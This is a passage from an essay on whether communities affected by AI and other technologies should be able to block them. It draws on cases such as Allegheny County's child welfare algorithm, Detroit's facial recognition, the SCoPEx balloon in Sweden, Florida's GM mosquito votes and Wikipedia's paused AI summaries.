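The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives a family in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score when someone reports suspected maltreatment to the child welfare hotline. The county sought bids for "decision support tools" in 2014 and began using the tool in August 2016. The county later wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" throughout, and that it had held six meetings about the project, three of them early on with "key external stakeholders".

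An evaluation of the process shows that these stakeholders were the department's own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document showing that the families whom the county would score took part. People at the meetings asked a question about the tool's design. They wanted to know whether it would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already had.

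Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues talked to people affected by child welfare decisions for *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), which Pandey and Saxena cite. Families, by contrast, objected to a system that treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues later asked people in this position what could replace such systems, in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022).

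The county's reviewers examined accuracy, but a more accurate score would not resolve the objection about poverty. An ethical review that the county commissioned found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument. The county's 2024 evaluation examined errors and racial disparities, which are both important. One independent study found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often the county followed up a call, and that staff reduced the gap to 9%. But a county could close that gap completely and still use poverty to decide whom to suspect.

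The documents don't record any parent raising this at a meeting, though one may have. It did reach at least one person close to the project, since Rhema Vaithianathan, the first author of the report on the tool's development, also co-authored the 2019 study. By then the county had been using the tool for about three years.

#### Detroit

Project Green Light is a network of cameras at Detroit businesses that send live video to the police. In 2017 the police department added facial recognition to it under a contract with DataWorks Plus, without public input or a city council vote. Civil rights groups formed a coalition against it and spoke repeatedly at council hearings.

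The contract came up for extension on 29 September 2020. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that Detroit was using the technology on Black residents while "predominately white cities" were banning it. She objected to the technology's existence, so changing its threshold would not have satisfied her. The council extended the contract. James Tate, a council member, explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted the police to have "any and all tools".

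The coalition then sought a law to prevent a repeat. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy any new surveillance technology. But the police can go ahead without approval in "exigent circumstances". The department decides what qualifies, and the council can approve extensions in closed session. Petty called this a "predictable slippery slope". After years of campaigning, she described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that such exhaustion is itself a harm, which a city causes when it keeps collecting people's testimony and never gives a real reply.

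#### How much the records explain

Allegheny fits the argument well. Detroit fits it less well, because the council heard a clear demand to end the programme and voted that demand down. Pandey and Saxena say that the council's deliberation turned a criticism of racial surveillance into one preference among several, but their source for the meeting is a report by the local radio station WDET, not the council's minutes. Tate may have understood Petty and disagreed with her. In that case the obstacle was a lack of votes, and better records would not have helped.

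Critics of Missouri's home care algorithm, which the state dropped before use, had 1,200 trial assessments to show. Officials could check these against their own rules, which they could not do with Petty's statement about which cities ban facial recognition and which use it. People who can quantify their objections seem to have a better chance of stopping a project, and that favours groups with lawyers and researchers.

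Pandey and Saxena want agencies to publish every demand not to deploy a system, but they expect little from better records unless someone outside the agency has the legal power to act on them. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) proposes a procedure for policymakers that includes a log of arguments and counter-arguments. The procedure begins with terms of reference that set the limits of the discussion. If an official has already limited it to how a system should work, the log will contain no arguments about whether to have one.

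### When a model has no fixed use

These obstacles arise even when somebody can identify the affected people and describe the system to them. Both tasks are much harder with a foundation model, a general-purpose model that a company trains on a wide range of data and others adapt to their own tasks. When the company builds the model, nobody knows all the ways it will be used. The same model might later summarise medical notes, mark homework and filter the forum's posts, so the affected community is almost everyone.

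*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) examined how companies and researchers had tried to involve the public. Paid raters compared pairs of answers, and companies trained models to produce more of the kind the raters preferred. Outside experts tried to make models misbehave. Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for its model and kept those with wide agreement. Participants could affect how a model behaved but had little say over whether a company developed it, what data went into it or what people would use it for.

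Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. First, companies gain little by sharing control and may expose themselves to criticism. Second, the questions are too abstract. A teacher can say much more about whether she wants an AI tutor in her classroom than about whether a model should value being respectful above making its intentions clear.

One proposal is to move the discussion to where people can say something definite. In one invented case, patient groups pool recordings of different accents and dialects and use them to test a model that transcribes medical appointments. The patients and staff of each clinic then decide whether they want the model. This again ties the decision to build to an identifiable community, and the clinic could give its patients a real veto.

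The clinic's refusal would not affect the underlying model, though. Building the model itself affects some people, such as journalists whose articles a company used as training data. Suresh and colleagues suggest collective licensing for them through a body such as a media union, which could give them leverage by letting them withhold something the builder needs.

General-purpose models also leave affected people less time to object. To build a filter, the forum once had to collect posts, pay people to label them and train a classifier, which took months and gave members several chances to find out. Now a manager can write a paragraph of instructions for an existing model and have a filter running the same afternoon. There may be no tender or separate budget, and so no obvious point at which to consult anyone.

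### Asking before anything exists

The *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), by Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, is a toolkit meant for discussing a proposed public-sector AI system with several groups at an early stage. It was designed together with its intended users. It could help an agency whose staff have doubts but no occasion to voice them. However, the agency would still be free to ignore the guide, leave out the right people or reject the group's conclusion. Allegheny County could have worked through such a guide with only the professionals who came to its meetings.

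Consulting affected people early also does not, by itself, give them a say in whether to build a system, as a study in Los Angeles County shows. Wildfires there destroyed more than 16,000 buildings in January 2025. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 residents about a proposed phone app that would estimate a home's fire risk from photographs and recommend ways to reduce it. At that point, nobody had trained a model and the app existed only as sketched screens. Seven of the residents also joined a 90-minute online meeting.

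Twenty of the 30 said they would be likely or very likely to use the app. But in the 31 survey questions and four discussion prompts, the researchers never asked whether anybody should build it. They turned the answers into design requirements, even those that might have raised doubts about the project. For each answer, the last column of the table adds a question they could also have drawn from it.

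| What residents reported | Design requirement | Question about the decision to build |
|---|---|---|
| Cost might stop them from acting on the advice (19 of 29) | List free and cheap steps first | Would grants for the work protect more homes than an app? |
| Property rules might stop them (11 of 29) | Fit the advice to what each resident may change | Should the effort go to landlords and homeowners' associations? |
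| The app might end up "selling my info to insurance companies" | Keep insurers out unless the resident agrees | Should anyone create these scores at all? |

The residents might have answered all three questions in the app's favour, since most of them liked it. The researchers also sensibly wanted to let people shape the design while it could still change. But another survey question would have been easy to add, and it would have shown whether the 20 likely users wanted the app more than something else the money could buy.

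It would not have shown what the people hit hardest by the fires wanted. The researchers tried especially hard to recruit in Altadena, Pasadena and Pacific Palisades, the places that had inspired the project, but three of the 30 residents lived in Pasadena and none lived in the other two.

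## Who counts as the affected community, and who may speak for it?

If the Los Angeles researchers had asked whether anyone should build the wildfire app, they would also have had to decide whose answer counted. The app could affect people whose homes had burned, everyone who lives near dry hillsides, and, if insurers obtained its scores, homeowners across California. These groups might well disagree.

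Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini asks who should have a say in a decision for it to count as democratic. The answer matters more when there is a veto, because it also determines who can stop a project that other people want.

### Why the voters depend on the options

If the forum's filter only sorted reports for the moderators, it would mainly affect members who report abuse. If it hid posts, it would affect everyone who posts. If the company might later sell it to other websites, it could also affect people who have never visited the forum. The company therefore has to choose the options for the filter before it can identify who should vote, and in choosing them it already makes part of the decision.

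Goodin argued by elimination that almost everyone should have a vote on almost everything. We cannot count only the people the winning option affects, because we don't yet know which option will win. Nor can we count only those affected by the options on the agenda, because somebody had to set the agenda. That leaves everyone whom any possible option might affect. Goodin accepted this result, but it doesn't help the forum, because the members who face abuse every day would be a tiny fraction of the electorate.

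Under the narrower all-subjected principle, anyone whose posts the filter can hide would have a say. A woman without an account whom members abuse by name would not, though she may have more to gain from a good filter than most members. Even this narrower principle can include many people. A country's border controls bind the foreigners they keep out, so those foreigners might claim a vote on its immigration law. Valentini also describes an affinity principle, under which people with national, social or cultural ties decide together, and which suits the San better than the users of a website.

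### Weighting votes by what people stand to lose

Another solution is to include many people but give them unequal power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." Power includes votes, vetoes and the right to leave. A person's stake is how differently the options would affect her interests, so feeling strongly about a decision does not by itself give her a stake in it. Equal votes are fair in a general election because everyone's stakes are roughly equal. If only one person has a stake in a decision, such as what she herself believes, she alone should decide.

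They give a precise version for voting. Let *I*(*x*) measure how well a person's interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that makes a gain count for more when it goes to someone worse off. In a vote between *x* and *y*, her vote has the weight

|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|.

If everyone votes for the option that serves her interests better, *x* wins exactly when the sum of *f*(*I*(*x*)) over all voters is larger than the sum of *f*(*I*(*y*)). This is because the total weight of the votes on each side equals what that side stands to gain. The winner is therefore the option with more total benefit, when benefits to people who are worse off count for more.

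Leaving aside the extra allowance, suppose the forum has 1,000 members, 100 of whom belong to a minority. The other 900 would each gain one unit from a filter because threads would be more pleasant.

| Proposal, compared with no filter | Weight for | Weight against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide posts; each minority member loses 12 units | 900 | 1,200 | Rejected |
| Hide posts; 20 minority members gain 12 units and 80 lose 12 | 1,140 | 960 | Approved |
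| Only sort reports; each minority member loses 2 units | 900 | 200 | Approved |

An ordinary majority vote would approve all three proposals. With weighted votes, the minority can block a filter that would hurt all its members badly, but not one that would hurt them slightly or one on which they are seriously divided. The minority thus has something like a veto, but only over some proposals. Brighouse and Fleurbaey stress that stakes need to be measured separately for each pair of options, since someone may care a great deal whether there is a filter but very little which of two filters it is.

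Somebody has to decide that the loss is 12 units and not 2, and the company has an interest in the lower figure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed when the stakes are known, because we often know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which side they are on. On the forum, anyone can see that a filter for anti-gay abuse matters more to gay members than to others, but not how many of them want it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle as a rough guide, and few organisations could apply the formula exactly. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also want to weight votes by how much a decision affects people, but they reject this method.

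### Two votes in the Florida Keys

In November 2016, two overlapping electorates voted on a proposal by the British company Oxitec to test genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. These islands make up most of the populated part of Monroe County. The mosquitoes were male *Aedes aegypti* whose offspring would die before adulthood. Females of the species spread dengue and Zika. KFF Health News' *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Split A Straw-Poll Vote In The Florida Keys* (2016) explains that Oxitec liked the small community of Key Haven as a site because seawater and a highway isolated its mosquitoes.

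The question on Key Haven's ballot, which ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016) reproduces, was whether voters favoured a trial "in Key Haven". A similar question went to the county. Roen, in *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*, gives the counts:

| | For | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 | 419 | 35% |
| Monroe County | 23,218 | 16,912 | 58% |

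Reports differ on whether the county's total included Key Haven's 643 votes, but they were too few to change the result either way. Each Key Haven vote would have had to count about 33 times as much as a vote elsewhere to change it. Key Haven's residents did have more at stake, since Oxitec planned to release three million mosquitoes among their houses, but no one knows whether they had 33 times as much.

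Neither vote was binding. The decision belonged to the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District, whose five commissioners are elected. Scientific American reported that most of them had said they would follow the public vote, but they could not follow both votes because the results conflicted. On 19 November they dropped Key Haven and approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys, according to KUNC's *Florida Keys Approves Trial Of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes To Fight Zika*. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* gives the commissioners' vote as three to two.

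This compromise makes sense if the two electorates were answering different questions. The whole county had a stake in whether to hold a trial, because it had suffered from dengue and might gain a way to control it. The choice between Key Haven and another neighbourhood mattered mostly to those two places. The board let the county decide whether to hold a trial and in effect gave Key Haven a veto over hosting it.

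Key Haven's residents could refuse because they knew in advance that they were the site, but nobody had yet chosen the other neighbourhood, so its residents had no such veto. In August 2020 the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District announced that its board had approved a new Oxitec trial by four votes to one (*FKMCD Board APPROVES Oxitec Mosquito Pilot Project in Florida Keys*, 2020). Friends of the Earth, which opposed the trial, complained in *GMO mosquitoes approved for release in Florida Keys* that the board had turned down a proposal for another referendum and that nobody had said where the release would be.

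### The balloon flight in Sweden

A neighbourhood can reasonably object to mosquitoes in its own gardens. A harder case arose in Sweden in 2021, when an Indigenous organisation objected to an experiment from which it expected no local harm.

The project was the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, which David Keith and Frank Keutsch had started at Harvard University. It concerned solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. One way to do this would be to put fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. SCoPEx would have released a small amount of these particles from a balloon and measured how they behaved.

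The planned flight in Sweden would not have released anything. The Keutsch Group described it as a test of the balloon's steering, power and communications, and compared it with the more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights of 2019. The group wanted to fly in June 2021 from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna, in the far north. It chose Sweden because the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation had a slot that summer and American operators did not, and because the balloon would come down where very few people live. The group promised not to fly without approval from an outside advisory committee set up by Harvard, and asked the committee to decide by 15 February.

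Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. No one from the project had consulted them. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the dispute, reports that the Saami Council learned of the flight that February from two organisations that campaign against geoengineering, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group. The Council represents Saami organisations in the four countries. The study suggests that the researchers had hoped the Saami would not notice. This is a guess, and the fact that the team had published its plans counts against it.

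On 24 February the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental organisations wrote to the advisory committee. According to the council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, they said the technology could have catastrophic consequences, complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society, and asked for the flight to be cancelled. *Dimming the midnight sun?* reports that they also objected to nearly all the committee's members living in the United States, and that they wanted such research to wait for a global consensus.

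The committee recommended suspending flights in Sweden until it had consulted the public there, including Indigenous people, and the research team agreed. Kahn and Levien (2021) report in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* that Harvard announced the postponement on 31 March. In June the council sent Harvard a second letter, signed by more than 30 Indigenous organisations, asking it to end the project. According to The Harvard Crimson, Keith told the New York Times that the team was thinking of moving the test to the United States.

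The balloon never flew. The team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and on 18 March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. Harvard's notice of the closure, Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, gives no reason. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Keith had already conceded about Kiruna that "if it is Harvard against indigenous peoples, we can't proceed." *Dimming the midnight sun?*, which quotes him, calls the result effectively the kind of veto that Indigenous peoples have sought for decades against mines and other projects on their land. The council had no legal power over the flight, so its influence depended on Harvard's concern for the university's reputation.

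### Should the launch site decide?

Åsa Larsson Blind explained the council's reasons in C2G's *An interview with Åsa Larsson Blind, Vice-President of the Saami Council* (2022). She said the experiment was very limited and that she had not understood it to threaten the local environment. The council objected to the experiment's purpose, because it saw solar geoengineering as disrespectful to nature and as a "quick fix" that would leave the causes of climate change in place. She did not reject research in general, and thought it was for the global community to discuss which kinds of knowledge it wanted to use.

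The interviewer asked whether people at a launch site should have a greater right to say no than, for example, people in tropical countries. Larsson Blind did not claim a greater right. She said the council had spoken up "not because we would be more affected" but because the Saami would also be affected, and she called for international forums in which Indigenous peoples could participate fully.

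Scientists replied that stopping research also harms people. In Northeastern University's *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, the climate scientist Ken Caldeira warned that a government might one day use the technology in haste, without understanding it. He thought that stopping harmless experiments set "a very dangerous precedent". The ecologist Jessica Hellmann pointed out that research might show the idea to be harder than people thought. Keutsch, however, said in the same article that he shared some of the council's ethical worries. When the project ended, the climate economist Gernot Wagner told Temple (2024), in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, that if responsible researchers withdrew, irresponsible people would have more room to act.

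The two sides were talking about different decisions. The people near Kiruna have the most at stake in whether to fly a balloon that releases nothing, but it is not much. Nearly everyone has an enormous stake in whether to develop a way of dimming the sun. The Saami have particular reason to worry because reindeer herding depends on the weather, but so does farming in India, and some farmers there might want the research. The small population near a launch site is a poor substitute for everyone the technology could affect.

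The council's demand for a global consensus has the opposite fault. Taken literally, it would let any dissenting country stop the research for everyone, and *Dimming the midnight sun?* warns that such a high bar could lead others to exclude the council from future discussions. The council also opposed the project "in Sweden or elsewhere", in the words of the *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project*. It had a strong claim to speak about Saami land but no such authority over Arizona, where the team had once planned to fly.

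A right to refuse a launch is still defensible if it covers only the launch. People who control a territory can usually turn away a visitor without proving that he would do damage, and the visitor can go elsewhere. This is roughly what Key Haven got. Such a right would have left Harvard free to look for another site, and left the larger question to a body with a wider membership. No such body existed for geoengineering research, which helps explain why the whole argument centered on one balloon. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), co-written by the advisory committee's former chair, argues that setting rules in advance can reduce such tensions. The committee's closing statement, posted by Lockley (2024) in *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, makes a more modest recommendation, that the researchers hold a thorough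 discussion with local people before any future flight.

### When nobody has authority to consent

The Saami Council is a non-governmental organisation. The Saami also have elected parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland, and under the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights, states should seek consent through Indigenous peoples' "own representative institutions". Harvard therefore had representative bodies it could have asked, but most affected communities have neither a parliament nor a council.

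Medical researchers have long faced this difficulty. In their influential paper *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research* (2000), the bioethicists Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel argue that which protections work for a community depends on how it is organised. A community can consent only if it has a legitimate political authority that can make decisions for its members, as many Indigenous nations do. They say researchers should then get permission from both the authority and each participant. People who share a disease usually have no such authority, but they may have associations that know their concerns. Weijer and Emanuel say researchers should consult these associations, though their disapproval isn't binding.

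The rule is sensible because an association's chairman can't give away other people's rights. But even where an authority exists, it may not speak for its people. *Dimming the midnight sun?* describes an experiment that added iron to the ocean off Haida Gwaii, in British Columbia. One of the islands' two Haida band councils consented, but the other did not, and many Haida people said that the approving council had not expressed the majority's view. By contrast, researchers who sprayed seawater to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef got the consent of the Manduburra, the traditional owners, and took one of their representatives along as an observer.

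Individual consent is only a partial solution. *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* distinguishes studies that measure only mosquito populations from those that also measure disease in people. A resident can decline to give a blood sample for a disease study, but she can't keep the mosquitoes out of her garden if her neighbours agree to the release.

A filter is like the insects in this respect, and the forum's gay and transgender members are like people who share a disease. They have common interests and perhaps a few associations, but no government. Under Weijer and Emanuel's rule, the company should consult them but doesn't need their consent. Suppose, though, that one section of the forum elects its own moderators, and its members have voted on its rules for ten years. Those moderators would have a decent claim to accept or refuse a filter for that section, but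 not for the rest of the forum.

The people most exposed to a system are often the least organised, sometimes because organising is dangerous for them, so the rule gives them the weaker protection. The asylum applicants in the British pilot had no council that could have refused on their behalf. The rule also gives a company a reason to discourage its users from forming one. Where a community has no recognised authority, it would be fairer to help people choose representatives before building than to go ahead after a workshop.

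### How much members of a targeted group agree

Whether representatives can speak for a group depends partly on how much its members agree. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) ran the largest study of such agreement about online abuse, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They recruited 17,280 Americans through a website for paid tasks to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and were not unanimous on 85% of them.

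That figure is higher than it would be for ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately picked many comments they expected people to disagree about. People also saw the comments without the conversations around them.

LGBTQ+ participants' odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other participants, after the researchers allowed for age, religion and other traits. If other people flagged 20% of comments, LGBTQ+ people would flag about 29%. A company that ignored the group would miss this average difference. But religion mattered at least as much. People to whom religion was very important had 1.84 times the odds of those to whom it was not important at all. For people who had been targets of toxic content, the odds were 1.48 times those of people who had not. So a devout lesbian and a secular one may disagree about whether a post is toxic, even though it insults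 them both.

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether adjusting a classifier to someone's group makes it work better for that person. They looked for the threshold on Perspective's scores that best matched people's own choices about which comments they wanted to see. A single threshold for everyone matched those choices 37% of the time. Setting separate thresholds by LGBTQ+ identity did not improve the match rate, and setting them by age, the most useful trait, improved it by about 21%. Setting one for each individual raised the average to 68%.

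The last result is probably inflated, since the researchers seem to have tested each personal threshold on the same 20 or so comments they used to choose it. The absence of any gain from LGBTQ+ identity is harder to explain away, and it fits with the low agreement that Chance, Pattichis and colleagues found in 2026 when they asked people to judge slurs against their own group. Neither study asked whether a platform should have a classifier. Kumar and colleagues came closest by asking whether sites should remove the comments. People can agree that a post is vile and still disagree about whether a machine, or anyone, should take it down. Of Kumar and colleagues' participants, 30% would not have removed any of the comments, and one in ten of these had rated at least one comment extremely toxic.

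### Elected bodies, advocates and random panels

With so much disagreement, how representatives are chosen can decide the answer. Three methods are common, and the Florida and Saami cases show how each can go wrong.

Voters can remove elected representatives. On the day of the mosquito referendums, three of the mosquito board's five seats were up for election, and a commissioner who had served for 20 years lost his seat (WLRN 2016). But elections usually group voters by where they live, and the people a system affects most may be a small minority in every district. Key Haven, for example, had 1.6% of the county's votes. A separate election for the affected group needs a list of who is in it, and many of the forum's gay and transgender members would not want the forum to keep one.

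Advocacy groups don't need a list of who is affected. They already exist, know the subject, and can speak for people who would be afraid to speak for themselves. Campaigners told the Saami about the balloon. But the people these groups speak for have no way to correct them. The woman who led the protest against the mosquito trial lived a few miles from Key Haven, and Roen reports that her petition had more than 168,000 signatures. The county had about 75,000 people, so at least 93,000 signers must have lived elsewhere. Key Haven's voters did agree with her, but nobody could have known that from the petition.

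Allies can also have aims of their own. The ETC Group attacked the cloud experiment over the Great Barrier Reef without mentioning that the Manduburra had approved it. *Dimming the midnight sun?* concludes that the group seemed to care about Indigenous consent only when Indigenous people shared its opinion. The study also notes that environmentalists have backed wind farms that harm Saami reindeer herding. A company can exploit advocates' differing aims by inviting only those who are likely to agree with it.

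Random selection is the best protection against both kinds of bias, because neither the company nor the campaigners choose who takes part. It also reaches people who would never sign a petition or attend a meeting. *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified "Sterile" Mosquitoes* describes a survey in the Keys four years before the referendums, for which researchers drew 400 homes at random from county property records to ask people what they knew and thought about the proposed release. However, random selection can't correct for what people have already heard. The outreach before the survey had called the mosquitoes "sterile", although they mate and their offspring die as larvae or pupae.

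A small panel can also misrepresent the community. Suppose 60% of the forum's minority members oppose the filter. A random panel of 20 of them would have a majority against it about 76% of the time, a tie 12% of the time and a majority in favour 13% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of a majority against rises to 97%. If the company instead drew 20 people from the forum's whole membership, and the minority made up 5% of it, the panel would have a 36% chance of including no minority members.

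The forum could recruit a panel of 100 gay or transgender members without keeping a register of them. It would reach that number if it invited 8,000 members at random, one in four replied, and 5% of those said in confidence that they were gay or transgender. This method relies on people answering honestly. If just 1% of the other 1,900 people who replied lied about belonging to the group, perhaps to sabotage the filter, they would add 19 impostors, or about 16% of the enlarged panel. The company could reduce this risk by inviting only long-standing members, but that would leave out newcomers, who may get the worst of the abuse.

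The methods work better together than alone. An advocacy group could write the case against the filter, so that the panel does not hear only from the company, and the panel could then vote by secret ballot and publish the count. The company could then see whether the panel was closely divided, say 52 to 48, or nearly unanimous, say 95 to 5, which it could not learn from a spokesman who simply reports that "the community" objects.

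## What has happened where communities could block a project?

Even a panel that voted 95 to 5 against the filter could only advise the forum's company. Communities rarely have more power than that in computing. In Oakland, California, the police need the elected council's approval before they buy a surveillance tool. Wikipedia's volunteer editors and the tenants of a Brooklyn housing complex had no veto, but the owners of the planned systems gave way in both cases. There is more evidence about buildings. American voters have begun to block the data centres where AI systems run, and towns in several countries have been deciding since the 1990s whether to host nuclear waste.

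| Project | Who could block it | Source of the power | How they used it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police surveillance tools, Oakland | City council, advised by a citizens' commission | City ordinance | Approved some tools with conditions, banned others | Some stopped, some changed |
| AI summaries, Wikipedia | Volunteer editors | Their unpaid work | Objected in an open discussion | Paused before the main trial |
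| Facial recognition entry, Brooklyn | State housing agency, to which tenants could object | Rent regulation | Filed a joint objection | Landlord withdrew |
| Data centres, United States | Local voters | Local ballots | Chose restriction in 40 of 41 votes | Some sites closed, too early to see what moved |
| Nuclear waste sites, five countries | Towns, a county, a canton and a state | National or cantonal law, or a government promise | Accepted in two countries, refused in three | Went ahead, moved or stalled |

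### Surveillance tools in Oakland

In 2013 Oakland and its port were building the Domain Awareness Center, a control room that would have combined camera feeds, licence plate records and other data from across the city. After months of protest, the city council voted in March 2014 to confine it to the port. Campaigners then pressed for a permanent check, and in January 2016 the city set up the Privacy Advisory Commission, a body of nine volunteers. A 2018 ordinance gave the commission a role in every purchase of surveillance technology.

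A city department that wants such a tool must explain its purpose and effects in writing, take a draft policy for its use to the commission, and then ask the council for approval. According to Pandey and Saxena, who compared Oakland with Allegheny County and Detroit, the council must consider the commission's recommendation before it can approve a tool. It must also find that the benefits to residents justify the costs, that residents' civil liberties and civil rights will be protected, and that no alternative with a lower cost or less effect on those rights would work as well. So before Oakland buys a tool, someone has to answer the kind of question raised by the woman at the forum's workshop, who asked why the company needed a filter when it could hire more moderators.

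The commission cannot stop a purchase. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go to the council without one. The council holds the veto, and it answers to all of Oakland's voters. The people the police watch most closely may be a small share of those voters.

The council banned the city's use of facial recognition in 2019 and predictive policing in 2021. It has also approved drones, gunshot detectors and licence plate readers, with written rules for their use. In December 2025 it approved a contract for licence plate cameras from Flock Safety, although the commission had recommended against it.

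Getting the police to follow the ordinance has been difficult. Secure Justice, a civil liberties group run by the commission's chair, went to court in 2021. Pandey and Saxena report its claim that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the law by not providing documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to get information from city departments. Like Detroit's, the ordinance also has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the campaign's organisers immediately recognised as a way around it.

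Pandey and Saxena still think Oakland partly escaped the "legibility trap". Allegheny County held meetings and reported that it had, whereas Oakland's council must by law consider the commission's advice before deciding. Pandey and Saxena credit years of political organising for this difference. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed some version of the law.

### AI summaries on Wikipedia

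The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, announced on 2 June 2025 that it would try putting AI-generated summaries at the top of articles. Many of the volunteers who write those articles were appalled. The Foundation paused the plan less than two weeks later.

The Foundation had already tested the summaries. According to MediaWiki's *Simple Article Summaries*, the Foundation's own project page, a group of editors discussed the idea at a conference in August 2024 and saw promise in it, but wanted some control over what the machine wrote. Eight people then tried a prototype. From 4 to 17 December 2024, the Foundation showed summaries to readers who had installed a browser extension for testing new features. The summaries appeared 10,198 times and readers opened them 825 times. Of the 101 responses to a question about whether the summary was useful, about 75% were positive.

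The Foundation next planned a two-week trial for June 2025, in which a small percentage of readers on the mobile site could choose to see the summaries. That trial never started, according to a correction in Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea* (2025). 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* describes the Foundation as pausing an experiment that "showed users" summaries, but only the earlier test with the extension had done so.

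Some editors objected to the quality of the summaries. Soni, Robertsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Happy 7 millionth!*, an article in the editors' own newspaper, that editors criticised inaccuracies in the sample summary, of the article on dopamine. They also found inaccuracies and some promotional wording in summaries from the December test. Other objections were to having summaries at all. One editor begged the Foundation not to test them "on mobile or anywhere else". Another complained that the feature would put a single unreliable author at the top of every article and give everyone else no control over it.

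The Foundation's plans partly support the complaint about control. The trial covered only the display of summaries, and the Foundation had left ways of editing them to a later experiment. It was also preparing to survey editors on how to add, remove and check summaries, and so assumed that there would be summaries. It planned to judge the trial by whether readers opened more than 4% of the summaries and whether they spent less time on the site or visited fewer pages, none of which would show whether the summaries were accurate.

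The Foundation runs the servers and could legally have gone ahead. In 2014 it had overruled German-language editors who voted against a new image viewer, creating a technical lock to stop volunteer administrators from switching the viewer off. It did not remove the lock until the following year. But the Foundation depends on volunteers to write and correct the encyclopedia, and during the dispute about summaries, one volunteer said they would not feel comfortable contributing to a site that had them. Editors could withhold their work, which gave them the same kind of leverage as forum members who withhold their posts as training data.

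Readers had no such leverage and no vote. The 75% figure is poor evidence of what they wanted, because it comes from people who had installed an extension for trying new features, opened a summary and answered a question about it. The editors' anger is even weaker evidence of what readers wanted. The Foundation wanted summaries because it thought many articles were much too hard for the average adult to read. The editors in effect decided for the rest of the affected community, including people who struggle with those articles.

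The Foundation told reporters that it had no plans to introduce summaries "without editor involvement", which is a weaker commitment than requiring editors' consent. On 20 March 2026, editors barred the use of large language models to write or revise articles on the English-language Wikipedia, with limited exceptions for copyediting and translation. Quartz reports that the vote was 40 to 2, so 42 people decided the matter for an encyclopedia with seven million articles. The policy does not cover features the Foundation might build around the articles.

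The same editors have accepted other kinds of automation. Bots need approval to run on Wikipedia, and one of them, ClueBot NG, has used machine learning to find and undo vandalism since 2010. Much like the forum's filter, this classifier acts on people's writing before anyone has reviewed it. In September 2026, the English-language Wikipedia also turned on a tool that warns people who paste in text from a chatbot.

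### Facial recognition at a Brooklyn housing complex

Atlantic Plaza Towers is a pair of apartment buildings in Brownsville, Brooklyn, with more than 700 rent-stabilised homes. In 2018 its landlord, Nelson Management, applied to replace the key fobs at its doors with facial recognition. The company needed permission from the state housing agency, Homes and Community Renewal, because New York's rent rules limit how far a landlord can change the services in such buildings. Tenants therefore received official notice of the plan before it took effect and could send objections to the agency.

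Some tenants handed out leaflets in the lobby to inform their neighbours. The management responded with a letter that included security camera pictures of those tenants. On 1 May 2019, lawyers from Brooklyn Legal Services filed an objection with the agency on behalf of more than 130 tenants.

Most of the tenants were Black, and one of their arguments was that facial recognition made more mistakes with dark-skinned people, especially women. A more accurate system could have met that objection, but it would not have satisfied tenants who did not want their landlord to hold their biometric data, or who thought the cameras throughout the building were already enough surveillance. Some also suspected that the landlord wanted to attract richer tenants.

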